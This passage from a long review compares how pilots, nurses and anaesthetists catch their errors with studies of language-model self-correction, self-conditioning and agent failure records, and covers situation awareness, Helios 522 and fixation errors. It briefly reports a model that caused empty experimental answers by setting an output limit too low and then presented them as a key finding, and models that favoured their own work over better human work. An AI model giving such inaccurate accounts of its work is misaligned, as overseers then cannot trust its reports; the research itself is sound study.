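| Other staff on the ground | 4% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

(The overall column covers 224 reports and the other three cover 218.)

Air traffic controllers detected more than half of the errors, and the differences between types were not statistically reliable. An earlier study by Degani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 371 reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude. Controllers noticed 180 of these deviations, the pilot at the controls 104 and the other pilot 77.

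Alexander warns that pilots file reports mainly to protect themselves when a controller has seen them break a rule. A pilot who sets 3,000 feet by mistake, notices and corrects it has nothing to report, so the reports probably leave out many of the errors that pilots catch themselves. This may explain why these results seem to contradict the laboratory studies, with pilots appearing to catch few of their own errors and to be no better at catching slips than other types.

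### Why the rates differ

A detection rate is a share of some total, and each method uses a different total.

| Method | Errors in the total | Errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud and keystroke records | Nearly all errors in a short task | Errors that only arise or come to light over hours of work |
| Diaries | Errors that people noticed and wrote down | Unnoticed errors and many trivial ones |
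| Observation of nurses | Wrong or missing doses | Errors that the nurse corrected first |
| Incident reports | Errors that escaped early correction and that someone noticed and reported | Quickly corrected errors and those that nobody noticed |

The laboratory and aviation results can both be right. Suppose, for example, that a group of pilots makes 1,000 errors and immediately catches 90% of the slips, 40% of the lapses and 50% of the mistakes.

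| | Errors made | Caught at once | Left over | Share of those left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 600 | 540 | 60 | 21% |
| Lapses | 200 | 80 | 120 | 43% |
| Mistakes | 200 | 100 | 100 | 36% |
| All errors | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 100% |

A laboratory that counted every error would report a detection rate of 72%. If an incident system received only the 280 errors the pilots first missed, about one-fifth of them would be slips, even though slips made up most of the 1,000 errors. Alexander's sample had nearly the same mix, with 20% slips, 41% lapses and 39% mistakes. If the pilots later caught 24% of the missed errors, as in Alexander's reports, they would have caught 787 of the 1,000 in total.

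Many other starting figures would produce a similar result. Incident reports cannot be used to work out the true rates because nobody knows how many errors of each type the pilots made. Observers in the cockpit get closer to a full count because they also see errors that crews trap, meaning notice and correct before any harm is done.

The missing total also makes comparisons within the reports hard to interpret. Alexander expected pilots on highly automated aircraft to have more trouble noticing each other's errors. Instead, the other pilot caught the error in 26 of 121 reports from automated aircraft and only 7 of 124 from conventional ones. Pilots on automated aircraft may catch more of each other's errors, perhaps because extra displays show the target altitude. Or they may catch them later, after the error has become serious enough to report.

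Researchers must also decide when an error begins. Blavier and colleagues describe reaction-time studies in which partial errors, where the muscles for the wrong response only twitch, were ten times as common as completed errors. If partial errors counted, people would be catching at least ten of every eleven errors before they had any visible effect. Barker, by contrast, counted an error only once the patient had received the wrong dose or missed one.

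### Omissions and wrong plans

People usually catch their slips quickly and without help. They more often need a scheduled check or another person to catch an omission or a wrong plan. Allwood's results and the small share of slips in incident reports fit this pattern, although Rizzo's participants caught most of their mistakes when the database quickly gave them feedback.

Omissions are hard to notice partly because people remember their own actions poorly. Blavier and colleagues report that people asked whether they have done something tend to look for its result, such as sugar in the coffee, instead of trying to remember doing it. This works badly when the action leaves no obvious trace.

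In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 airline reports from 2001. Pilots' memory failures appeared in 75 of them, and in all but one of those, pilots forgot to do something they had intended to do. In 13 cases, the crew landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to switch their radio from the approach controller to the tower.

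An approach controller usually tells the crew to switch at once, so the instruction is a good reminder. In these cases, the controller had told them to switch later, and the intention faded while they were busy with the landing. Once they had passed the usual point for switching, little in the cockpit suggested that they had not switched. Nowinski and colleagues add that pilots can confuse the current approach with their many memories of landings with clearance.

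Most of the crews discovered the omission just after landing, when they went to make the routine switch to ground control and found the radio still on the approach frequency.

Alexander's crews also discovered lapses most often through routine checks, which accounted for 17 of the 36 lapses with a known cue. Routine checks revealed about a third of mistakes, roughly as many as unexpected outcomes did. These samples are small, and the differences between error types were not statistically reliable. But routine checks have a clear advantage for catching omissions, because people make them without first suspecting an error.

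The check must also happen at the right moment. One pilot in Nowinski's sample turned on two fuel pumps and started a clock as a reminder to turn them off. The clock had no alarm, and the pilot became absorbed in a discussion about altitude. When the pilot looked up, the tank had just reached zero.

Often someone else has the information needed to detect a wrong plan. A pilot who mishears an instruction can check the aircraft only against the misheard version, whereas the controller knows both the original instruction and what the aircraft is doing. Alexander suggests this is one reason controllers detect so many errors. The other pilot may also catch a misheard instruction by listening to the same radio channel.

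Other people may be especially good at noticing mistakes. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Doireau and colleagues in which observers detected operators' mistakes more easily than their slips, the reverse of the usual pattern for one's own errors. Observers did better when they were experts and watched the error happen. Operators in control-room studies usually needed someone with a fresh view to notice a wrong diagnosis.

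In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason warns that mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, and that people may disagree about whether something was a mistake even after someone has pointed it out. It is not always clear what the best plan would have been. Researchers face the same uncertainty when they count mistakes.

People's confidence in their plan may also affect how often they catch their errors. Alexander's pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that people working out something new feel uncertain and look for signs that they are wrong, whereas people applying a familiar rule feel confident and do not. Rizzo's participants did not catch a larger share of their knowledge-based mistakes, and in one condition they missed far more of them than of their rule-based ones. If Alexander is right, a programmer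 who out of habit blamed the invoice fault on rounding would be less likely to question the diagnosis than one who had never seen such a fault.

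## Tests of how often agents catch their own errors

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had language models review their own answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy did not improve and often fell. Tyen and colleagues then found that models were poor at finding the error in a line of reasoning but could often repair it once told where it was. Both studies came before reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, largely by rewarding them for correct results. This reasoning often contains a "Wait" followed by a correction, so a reasoning model can catch some of its errors before it answers.

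It is hard to say how often models catch their own errors, because the measured rate depends heavily on which errors researchers count, as it does for typists and pilots.

### One error, two apparent authors

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot produce the right answer, or because it can but does not check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Given the sum 1 + 1 with the answer 3, one model corrected the error at length when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

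Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of own errors put right ÷ share of user's errors put right)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot is zero when the two rates are equal.

The test questions range from trivial ones to school mathematics to harder problems on which a language model had actually made mistakes. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%. The average was similar (63%) when Tsui switched to logic puzzles and object tracking.

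These percentages apply only to planted errors. Tsui also moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, where the models caught only 4–11% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, and possibly more, because a model can miss an error in someone else's text that it knows enough to correct. Still, the low figure fits the trivia experiment with Gemma, whose own errors fell on questions where its knowledge was weak.

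A planted error is closer to a slip, since the model would usually have given the right answer on its own. The errors that models make themselves on reasoning problems probably include many that are mistakes rather than slips, and for those, changing who appears to have written the error helps much less.

Planted errors also differ from real ones because the model did not make them. Logan and Crump's typists did not slow down after errors that a program had inserted, because their fingers had made no mistake. A model that continues from a planted error is in a similar position, which could raise or lower the measured detection rate. The model may reject a planted word more readily than a real slip, as in Lindsey's experiment with "bread", or it may miss the word because its own processing never went wrong.

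### What "Wait" changes

Tsui traces the blind spot to the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five collections of ordinary assistant replies, the median example contained none. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or rate example replies prefer polished ones, so an ordinary assistant model rarely trains on text in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

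If models can correct their own errors but don't do so by default, a small prompt might be enough to make them. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89% on average without further training. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply.

| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, after "Wait" | Reasoning version |
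|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

The word "Wait" brought most of these models nearly level with their reasoning versions at correcting their own errors. Tsui counted only replies that ended with the right answer, so objecting to the error was not enough. In two small models, Tsui also increased self-correction by shifting the activations for the model's own text towards those for a user's text. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism.

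The results don't measure false alarms, however, because every item contained an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would do well. "Wait" may have improved the models' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell errors from correct steps, or it may only have made them more willing to reconsider, which in a real task would also put correct steps at risk. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, prompting a model again in the middle of its reasoning did about as much harm as good.

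*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two effects. After each answer, the model must decide whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Withdrawing a wrong answer is a hit and withdrawing a right one is a false alarm, so a researcher can calculate d′ and the criterion. But the items are short questions, such as whether 0.000999 is larger than 0.00100, and the results may not apply to an agent estimating its chance of success halfway through a long task.

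Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some correct slightly more of their own errors than of the user's. But the blind spot compares these two correction rates, so it can be zero even when both are low. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had a blind spot of 0.5% on the problems with genuine errors, yet it reached the right answer in only 49% of cases, whether the error seemed to be its own or the user's.

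### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long task, an uncaught error usually stays in the context window. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects later steps. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and all the facts, nearly any error had to be a slip in carrying out the plan.

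The test counts a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the total should be 40 but the model has 45, and the next word is worth 10. An answer of 55 counts as correct, so an early error does not make every later turn count as wrong.

Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly. Yet even the best of those that answered without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If every step had the same accuracy p and the model never corrected itself, the number of steps that it could complete with a success rate of s would be

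steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

With an accuracy of 99% per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of self-correction. If the same model caught and repaired 80% of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.8%, and it would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 346 steps, five times as long.

However, accuracy fell as the runs went on. This may have been because the text was getting longer or because it was accumulating errors. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

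Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a history with no errors, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a long, correct history, but they still did worse as the number of earlier errors grew.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They say it happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a few worked examples and the model copies the pattern. The researchers also report self-conditioning in agents that did household tasks in a text-based world, answered research questions and shopped online.

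People usually slow down on the trial after an error, although this may not make them more accurate. A model told to answer directly cannot do this, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token and can take longer only by writing more.

People also tend to get better at a task with repetition, as Rizzo's participants did at noticing errors. Models may improve less. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports little evidence that models learned from experience when they played the same complex board game repeatedly.

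Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right result instead of a likely continuation. They add that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to the models' earlier answers.

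These models may therefore have avoided the influence of their errors without noticing them, somewhat like typists who correct a letter without knowing they did. Two other results are consistent with this. Deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning training, while telling models to verify their answers only partly solved it.

An agent with a longer task cannot always start over. To repair the invoice fault, it needs to remember which files it has read and what it found in them. That record includes the wrong diagnosis, and software that deleted the diagnosis might also delete the plan.

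### Records of failed runs

Keeping a running total gives an agent little opportunity for lapses and none for a wrong diagnosis. To study these errors, researchers annotate transcripts of realistic tasks that ended in failure, as in four well-known projects from 2025. MAST sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, some of which involve missing or faulty verification. TRAIL marks the errors in 148 long transcripts. AgentDebug assigns errors to an agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or to the surrounding system. Who&When records the decisive error in each failed run, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

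AgentDebug's categories come closest to the scheme of slips, lapses and mistakes. An action error is often a slip, a memory error is often a lapse, and most planning errors are mistakes. The match is loose because an agent that forgets a fact may then make a bad plan, and an annotator must decide where the failure began.

The decisive error also need not be the first. An agent may edit the wrong file at step 3, undo the edit at step 6, and settle on a wrong diagnosis at step 9. Only the diagnosis would count as decisive. The agent caught the editing error, but an annotator looking for the cause of the failure could easily miss that.

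Finding the decisive step is hard even with the whole transcript available. The best automatic method in the original Who&When study picked the right step 14% of the time, and the strongest model tested in the TRAIL study scored 11% on that study's task. Models have improved since, but even the strongest in the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues found the right step in only about half of short transcripts and a smaller share of long ones.

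Collections of failed runs are a poor source of detection rates because they leave out every run that the agent rescued. Incident reports filed by pilots have the same weakness. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in each of 100 runs and repairs 70 of the errors in time. A collection of its failures would contain only the other 30 runs, which would suggest that the agent never recovers. To estimate how often it does, researchers would also have to annotate the successful runs, much as cockpit observers record the errors that crews catch and correct.

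### Good work on the wrong problem

The kinds of error that models make appear to change as they improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a 2026 test in which models carry out projects that would take weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Weaker models failed at basic execution, and the types of error shifted as models improved. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. If better models make fewer slips, mistakes will account for a larger share of the remaining errors, and mistakes are the errors people find hardest to notice in their own work.

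Some of these mistakes occur before the work begins. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave models the raw material of a professional problem without saying what kind of problem it was. Models that failed outright still met about half of the less important criteria, producing polished work on the wrong problem. They had a program for doing calculations, so arithmetic was not the cause. When asked directly about the relevant concept from game theory (the study of decisions that depend on what others will do), the same models explained it correctly.

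An agent that misjudges the problem in this way has no reason to question its plan. The direct question shows that it has knowledge that would give it one, but nothing in the task prompts it to use that knowledge. Models in Tsui's experiment also failed to correct an error they were able to correct.

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as planning research and designing charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

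GPT-6 Astra had the empty answers and reported them, but it did not connect this surprising result with its own earlier action, which is the last of Sellen's conditions for detecting an error from its outcome. Staff in Barker's hospital study similarly tended to blame the illness or the drug for the effects of their own errors. Checking one empty answer might have revealed the cause, because the output would have stopped at the limit.

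*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of the same tests, in which none of the six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would weaken self-correction even in an agent that produced several versions, since it might keep the wrong one. These observations are about finished work and do not give the share of errors that the models caught while working.

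### Making models act on their doubts

If models fail to use knowledge that would expose their errors, software around the model could elicit it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The software asks the model for a judgement before it tries a problem, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing, and for further judgements of its solution afterwards. A controller then uses the judgements to decide whether to stop or try again, and combines several attempts where necessary. The researchers first used 100 separate examples to assess how informative the model's judgements were.

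This arrangement improved results on difficult problems in science, programming and image interpretation without changing the model. Some of the improvement over a single try may come from having more tries. But a controller also changes what happens next when the estimated chance of success is low, which the model often fails to do on its own.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) likewise changes how an agent directs its work without changing the underlying model. Its "meta-reasoning" agent had the highest score for every combination of model and test at the main budget settings. On one set of long reasoning problems, its average gain over a more direct form of control was 3.6 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.2 points and GPT-5.5 only 0.4. A controller that helps one model may therefore help another much less.

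### Learned habits and outside feedback

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, argue that agents mainly lack skills that training could supply. People learn habits for managing their own thinking, such as recalling what they were unsure about before changing the subject, looking for the best case against a conclusion they like, and deciding how much checking a question deserves. Much of the skill lies in doing these things at the right moment. With practice the habits become automatic, so people rarely write them down, and the text used to train models contains conclusions far more often than the checking behind them.

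*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) provides some support. It compared people thinking aloud, the method that Allwood and Rizzo used, with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more of their time than the models did thinking about how they were thinking. Models had useful checking behaviours available but often failed to use them without prompting, and they sometimes rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting models to follow a suitable line of thought improved performance on some problems but lowered it almost as often.

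Tsui's fine-tuning experiment is more direct evidence that training can instil a habit of correction. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained errors and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The tests were mathematical but more than 98% of the examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering what it had written.

Training a model to produce correct results does not teach it every habit of self-monitoring. On the AbstentionBench test, reasoning models were often worse than ordinary models at declining to answer questions that had no answer or left out necessary information. Some models' reasoning included expressions of doubt, but their final replies were confident. Developers may have to train models specifically to act on such doubts.

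Other researchers argue that reliable correction needs information from outside the model. Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which an agent at work cannot do. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction worked well where models had reliable external feedback. They found little good evidence that a model could correct itself just by being prompted to criticise its work, except in tasks unusually well suited to the method. They accepted that large-scale fine-tuning could make self-correction possible.

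The second-order model gives a reason to expect this, because an evaluation that shares its noise with the answer catches few errors, and running a program supplies evidence without that noise.

One large experiment fits that account. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Most of the studies were about small models, so that other agents could check every result by running the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours. Maier judged that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code. However, the count of corrections leaves out errors that nobody found, as a diary of errors does, so it can't be read as a detection rate.

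Separating slips and lapses from mistakes resolves much of the disagreement. The invoice agent could find its slip and its lapse by looking back at its plan, so training it to do that routinely could be enough for those errors. To find its mistake, the wrong diagnosis, it needs feedback from a recomputed invoice.

Even there, the agent must decide to recompute the invoice and then read the result correctly. GPT-6 Astra received outside feedback, in its case empty answers, and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Developers also used outside feedback to instill many of the habits of reasoning models, by rewarding answers that they could check. As an easier substitute, Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another agent so that it arrives as someone else's text. That would address the blind spot for planted errors, but if the second agent knows no more than the first, Tsui's figure of 4–11%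 suggests that it would expose few of the errors that models actually make.

The claim that better checking would help alignment rests on weaker evidence. Its supporters expect models to produce less work that is persuasive but wrong, to agree less readily with users, and to avoid actions they would reject on reflection. They accept that the same skills would make models generally more capable and could speed up the development of AI that improves itself. The main difficulty is that many questions in alignment research are conceptual, with no test to run and no agreed answer. Tsui's experiments and those of Sinha and colleagues all used problems with known answers, so they cannot show whether checking habits learned on such problems would carry over to questions that have no known answer.

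## Situation awareness in pilots and anaesthetists

Pilots and anaesthetists can miss a reading on a display, see it but misjudge what it means, or understand the present state of the aircraft or patient without foreseeing how it will change. The second failure is much like that of GPT-6 Astra when it misinterpreted its empty answers. Researchers who study situation awareness try to distinguish these failures, partly because they need different remedies. For example, a larger display may help people notice a number but not understand it.

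### Perception, comprehension and projection

The engineer Mica Endsley published the most widely used model of situation awareness in 1995. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applies the model's three levels to the operating theatre. Perception (level 1) means taking in information from the monitors, the patient, the surgical field and colleagues. Comprehension (level 2) means working out the patient's condition from that information. Projection (level 3) means estimating how that condition will change over the next minutes and hours. For example, an anaesthetist might notice that the blood pressure is falling, realise that the patient is bleeding, and order blood before the pressure becomes dangerous.

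In Endsley's model, situation awareness is what a person knows about a situation at a given moment, separate from the process of finding it out and from the decision that follows. A good or bad decision therefore doesn't by itself show how well the person understood the situation.

Attention and working memory limit how much a person can take in and hold in mind at once. Goals direct attention, so a pilot who is landing looks for different things from one who is cruising. A loud alarm can also draw the pilot's attention and change their goal.

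Experienced people get round some of these limits with mental models, which are stored knowledge of how a system works and how situations usually develop. A mental model lets a pilot quickly recognise a familiar pattern and anticipate what comes next. It also supplies expectations and usual values, which can be wrong. In one case that Schulz and colleagues examined, staff loaded a pump with ketamine at 50 milligrams per millilitre, the usual strength for sedation, although the order for this patient was 1 milligram per millilitre.

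The levels only partly match the division into slips, lapses and mistakes. In Endsley's scheme, forgetting a fact is an error of perception, so some lapses fall under level 1. Many mistakes fall under level 2, which covers errors of comprehension. The agent in the invoice example read the tax function accurately but misjudged its part in the fault, which in a person would be a level 2 error.

### The warning horn on Helios 522

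On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios left Larnaca for Athens with its pressurisation control set to manual. Engineers had left it on manual after a test, and the pilots missed this in their checks. As the aircraft climbed, the cabin did not pressurise. At about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn that the cabin air was getting too thin.

On that aircraft, the same horn also warned pilots if the aircraft was not set up correctly for take-off. The Helios pilots took it for the take-off warning and kept climbing. They had heard the horn, so the failure was one of comprehension. The take-off warning worked only on the ground, so they could have realised that they had misread the sound. But pilots rarely heard the cabin warning in flight and were more familiar with the horn as a take-off warning.

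A light then showed that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped, and others came on because the thin air was no longer cooling the electronic equipment properly. The captain radioed the airline about the take-off warning and the cooling system. The engineer who took the call said that he had asked whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic, and that the captain had replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. The pilots soon lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

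Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and people seldom notice it happening to them, so the captain's reply to the engineer is poor evidence of how a healthy pilot handles contradictory information. The misreading of the horn is better evidence because it happened earlier, at an altitude where the effects of low oxygen are usually mild.

### Questions during a simulation

Nobody could ask the Helios pilots what they believed when the horn sounded, but researchers can question operators in a simulator and also know the true state of the aircraft or patient. To use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers first work out which facts the job requires. They then freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the displays, ask the operator about those facts and score the answers against the simulator's records. An anaesthetist might answer as follows (the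 example is invented).

| Question | Level | Answer | True state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the heart rate? | Perception | 85 | 88 | Right, within the agreed margin |
| Why is the blood pressure falling? | Comprehension | Too much anaesthetic | Bleeding | Wrong |
| Will it recover within five minutes without treatment? | Projection | Yes | No | Wrong |

The pattern shows that this anaesthetist knows the readings but not what they mean. A single performance score, such as whether the patient survived, could not reveal this.

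One objection is that blanking the displays turns the exercise into a memory test. An air traffic controller may not remember an aircraft's height but may know where to find it, which is often enough in real work. Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to allow for this. The task continues with the displays on, and the operator signals when ready for a question. A long delay before that signal suggests a heavy workload. A quick, correct answer after it suggests that the operator knew the fact or where to look for it.

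Answering a SPAM question takes attention away from the task, and the question may alert the operator to something they had overlooked. Operators may also put off answering when they are busiest, which is probably when their awareness is worst.

In 2021, Endsley published a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of earlier studies) comparing SAGAT with SPAM. She concluded that SAGAT was better at detecting differences between conditions, such as two display designs, and that SPAM interfered more with the task. She had invented SAGAT, but a later review, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), partly supports her preference. It covers 14 earlier reviews and 38 measures of awareness. Most of the measures had little evidence that they were reliable and valid. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, though there were also concerns about how practical it is to use.

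Many of the alternatives ask people to rate their own awareness. This is easier, but people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. Someone who is confident in a misdiagnosis may give a high rating because nothing seems wrong. The rating may still be useful alongside a SAGAT score, because a rating far above the score reveals overconfidence.

SAGAT measures an operator's errors but does not help the operator notice them, because only the researcher knows the true state. The same limit will apply when researchers test agents on the state of their task.

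### Incidents sorted by level

Simulators cannot show which failures lead to trouble in real work, so researchers have also sorted incident reports by Endsley's levels. Jones and Endsley (1996) analysed 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Alexander also used. Because they found the reports by searching for the term "situational awareness", the sample can show how situation awareness errors divide among the levels, but not what share of all incidents they cause.

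Schulz and colleagues analysed 200 cases from a German system in which hospital staff anonymously report incidents and near misses. To avoid picking striking cases, they read the reports in order and kept those about an individual hospital patient in anaesthesia or critical care, reading 248 to reach 200. Two experts independently identified the critical action in each case, such as giving the wrong drug, and judged whether poor situation awareness lay behind it. They settled disagreements by reviewing the case again or discussing it with a third researcher.

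| Level of the error | Aviation, awareness errors | Anaesthesia and critical care, all cases | Anaesthesia and critical care, awareness errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | 38.0% | 46.6% |
| Comprehension | 20.3% | 31.5% | 38.7% |
| Projection | 3.4% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| None identified | – | 18.5% | – |

The last column shows the medical results recalculated as shares of the 163 cases with an awareness error, so that they can be compared with the aviation figures. Perception errors are the largest group in both fields, but their share is much smaller in medicine.

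Schulz and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that comprehension and projection depend on knowledge, and hospitals standardise training and staffing less than airlines do. The second is that a pilot always has an altimeter in view, whereas an anaesthetist has to decide which information to seek and whether an extra measurement is worth the risk to the patient.

But part of the difference could come from the coding. The two experts agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but two people who each said "yes" at random in 80% of cases would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. The experts agreed on the level of the error in only 67% of cases, with a kappa of 0.48.

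One rule also raised the share of errors classed as perception. When related errors occurred at several levels, the experts recorded only the most basic one. If a team did not attach an oxygen monitor and then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the case counted as an error of perception. By this rule, Helios 522 might well count as a perception error too, because the pilots overlooked the pressurisation setting before they misread the horn.

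Even the choice of which level to assign an error to can be arbitrary. Schulz and colleagues give the example of an anaesthetist who has no continuous blood pressure reading because nobody has placed a line in the patient's artery. The missing reading suggests an error of perception. But the anaesthetist may have decided against the line after misjudging the patient's risk, which suggests an error of comprehension or projection.

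### What hindsight adds

Incident reports are useful for identifying specific hazards. In one of the German cases, two pumps had their drugs swapped, so the one programmed for the anaesthetic propofol was delivering the painkiller remifentanil, and the one programmed for remifentanil was delivering propofol. The pump's display showed the drug's name in small type, which made the mix-up hard to see. In another case, someone used the wrong fluid to keep an arterial line open because its bag looked like the correct one. A hospital can act on such reports without knowing how common the errors are.

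The effect of poor awareness is harder to estimate, because the experts worked backwards from incidents. Suppose they found incomplete awareness in 80% of incidents. If anaesthetists also had incomplete awareness in 80% of uneventful operations, it would be no more common when something went wrong. To check, experts would need to assess uneventful operations in the same way, ideally without knowing the outcome.

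Knowing the outcome also makes some facts look more important than they did at the time. One patient had an old scar on the neck from a breathing tube. The anaesthetist, under time pressure, put the patient to sleep without looking into the history and then could not insert a new tube. The experts classed this as a failure of projection. The scar was a warning, but the report cannot show how many patients with similar scars have no such difficulty. The experts also put in this class a case in which a patient collapsed just after the surgeon inserted bone cement. The description does not make clear what should have led the anaesthetist to expect the collapse.

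*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by David Woods and colleagues, describes a busy weekend when the anaesthetist in charge at a large hospital assigned every available colleague, and herself, to operations that were already waiting. If a badly injured patient had arrived, nobody would have been free to help. No such patient arrived, the outcome was good, and the staff considered the day typical.

Injuries needing immediate surgery came in once or twice a week, mostly late in the evening or in the early morning. The anaesthetist took a small risk early in the day, partly so that staff would be free again by the time the risk grew. If an injured patient had arrived that afternoon, a reviewer might have recorded a failure to look ahead, even though she had looked ahead and accepted the risk. According to the book, reviewers who examine incidents one at a time easily mistake such a trade-off for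 a blunder.

### Holding on to a diagnosis

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows at one moment. A fixation error occurs when the person then holds to a diagnosis or plan despite evidence against it. David Gaba, an anaesthetist who helped develop realistic patient simulators, studied these errors in trainees handling simulated emergencies. Drawing on work by Véronique De Keyser and Woods, Gaba and colleagues describe three patterns of fixation error.

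In "this and only this", the person interprets every new sign to fit one diagnosis. In "everything but this", the person keeps investigating other possibilities and never commits to treating the serious problem. In "everything is OK", the person dismisses abnormal readings as equipment faults.

One of the German cases shows the first pattern and a way to correct it. After inserting a breathing tube, an anaesthetist saw no carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, a sign that the tube may be in the gullet instead of the windpipe. The anaesthetist assumed a blocked airway and pumped harder, which produced small movements in the carbon dioxide trace. The patient's oxygen level fell. A senior colleague then looked down the tube with a camera and found that it was in the gullet. The correction came from a second person using evidence that did not depend on the first interpretation.

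In 1984, Woods reported the same need for a fresh view among 23 experienced nuclear power crews who had dealt with 99 simulated plant emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their errors in carrying out actions, but their misdiagnoses came to light only when someone arrived from outside. The crews often had plenty of contrary evidence, but they explained it away or did not connect it with the diagnosis.

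The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had followed a similar course. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the panel suggested the valve was closed, but it only showed that the control system had sent the command to close it. For more than two hours, the operators believed the reactor had too much water when it had too little. A supervisor who had just come on shift then suggested closing a second valve behind the first, which stopped the leak.

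A newcomer has the advantage of not having spent the past hour interpreting the readings in light of one diagnosis. But if the crew begins by explaining what it thinks is wrong, the newcomer may adopt the same view. A newcomer who examines the readings first is more likely to judge them independently.

Crews detected none of their misdiagnoses, but this count may leave out wrong explanations that a crew considered and rejected before settling on one. Incident reports may likewise leave out errors that pilots corrected early. The finding therefore does not mean that people never revise a diagnosis.

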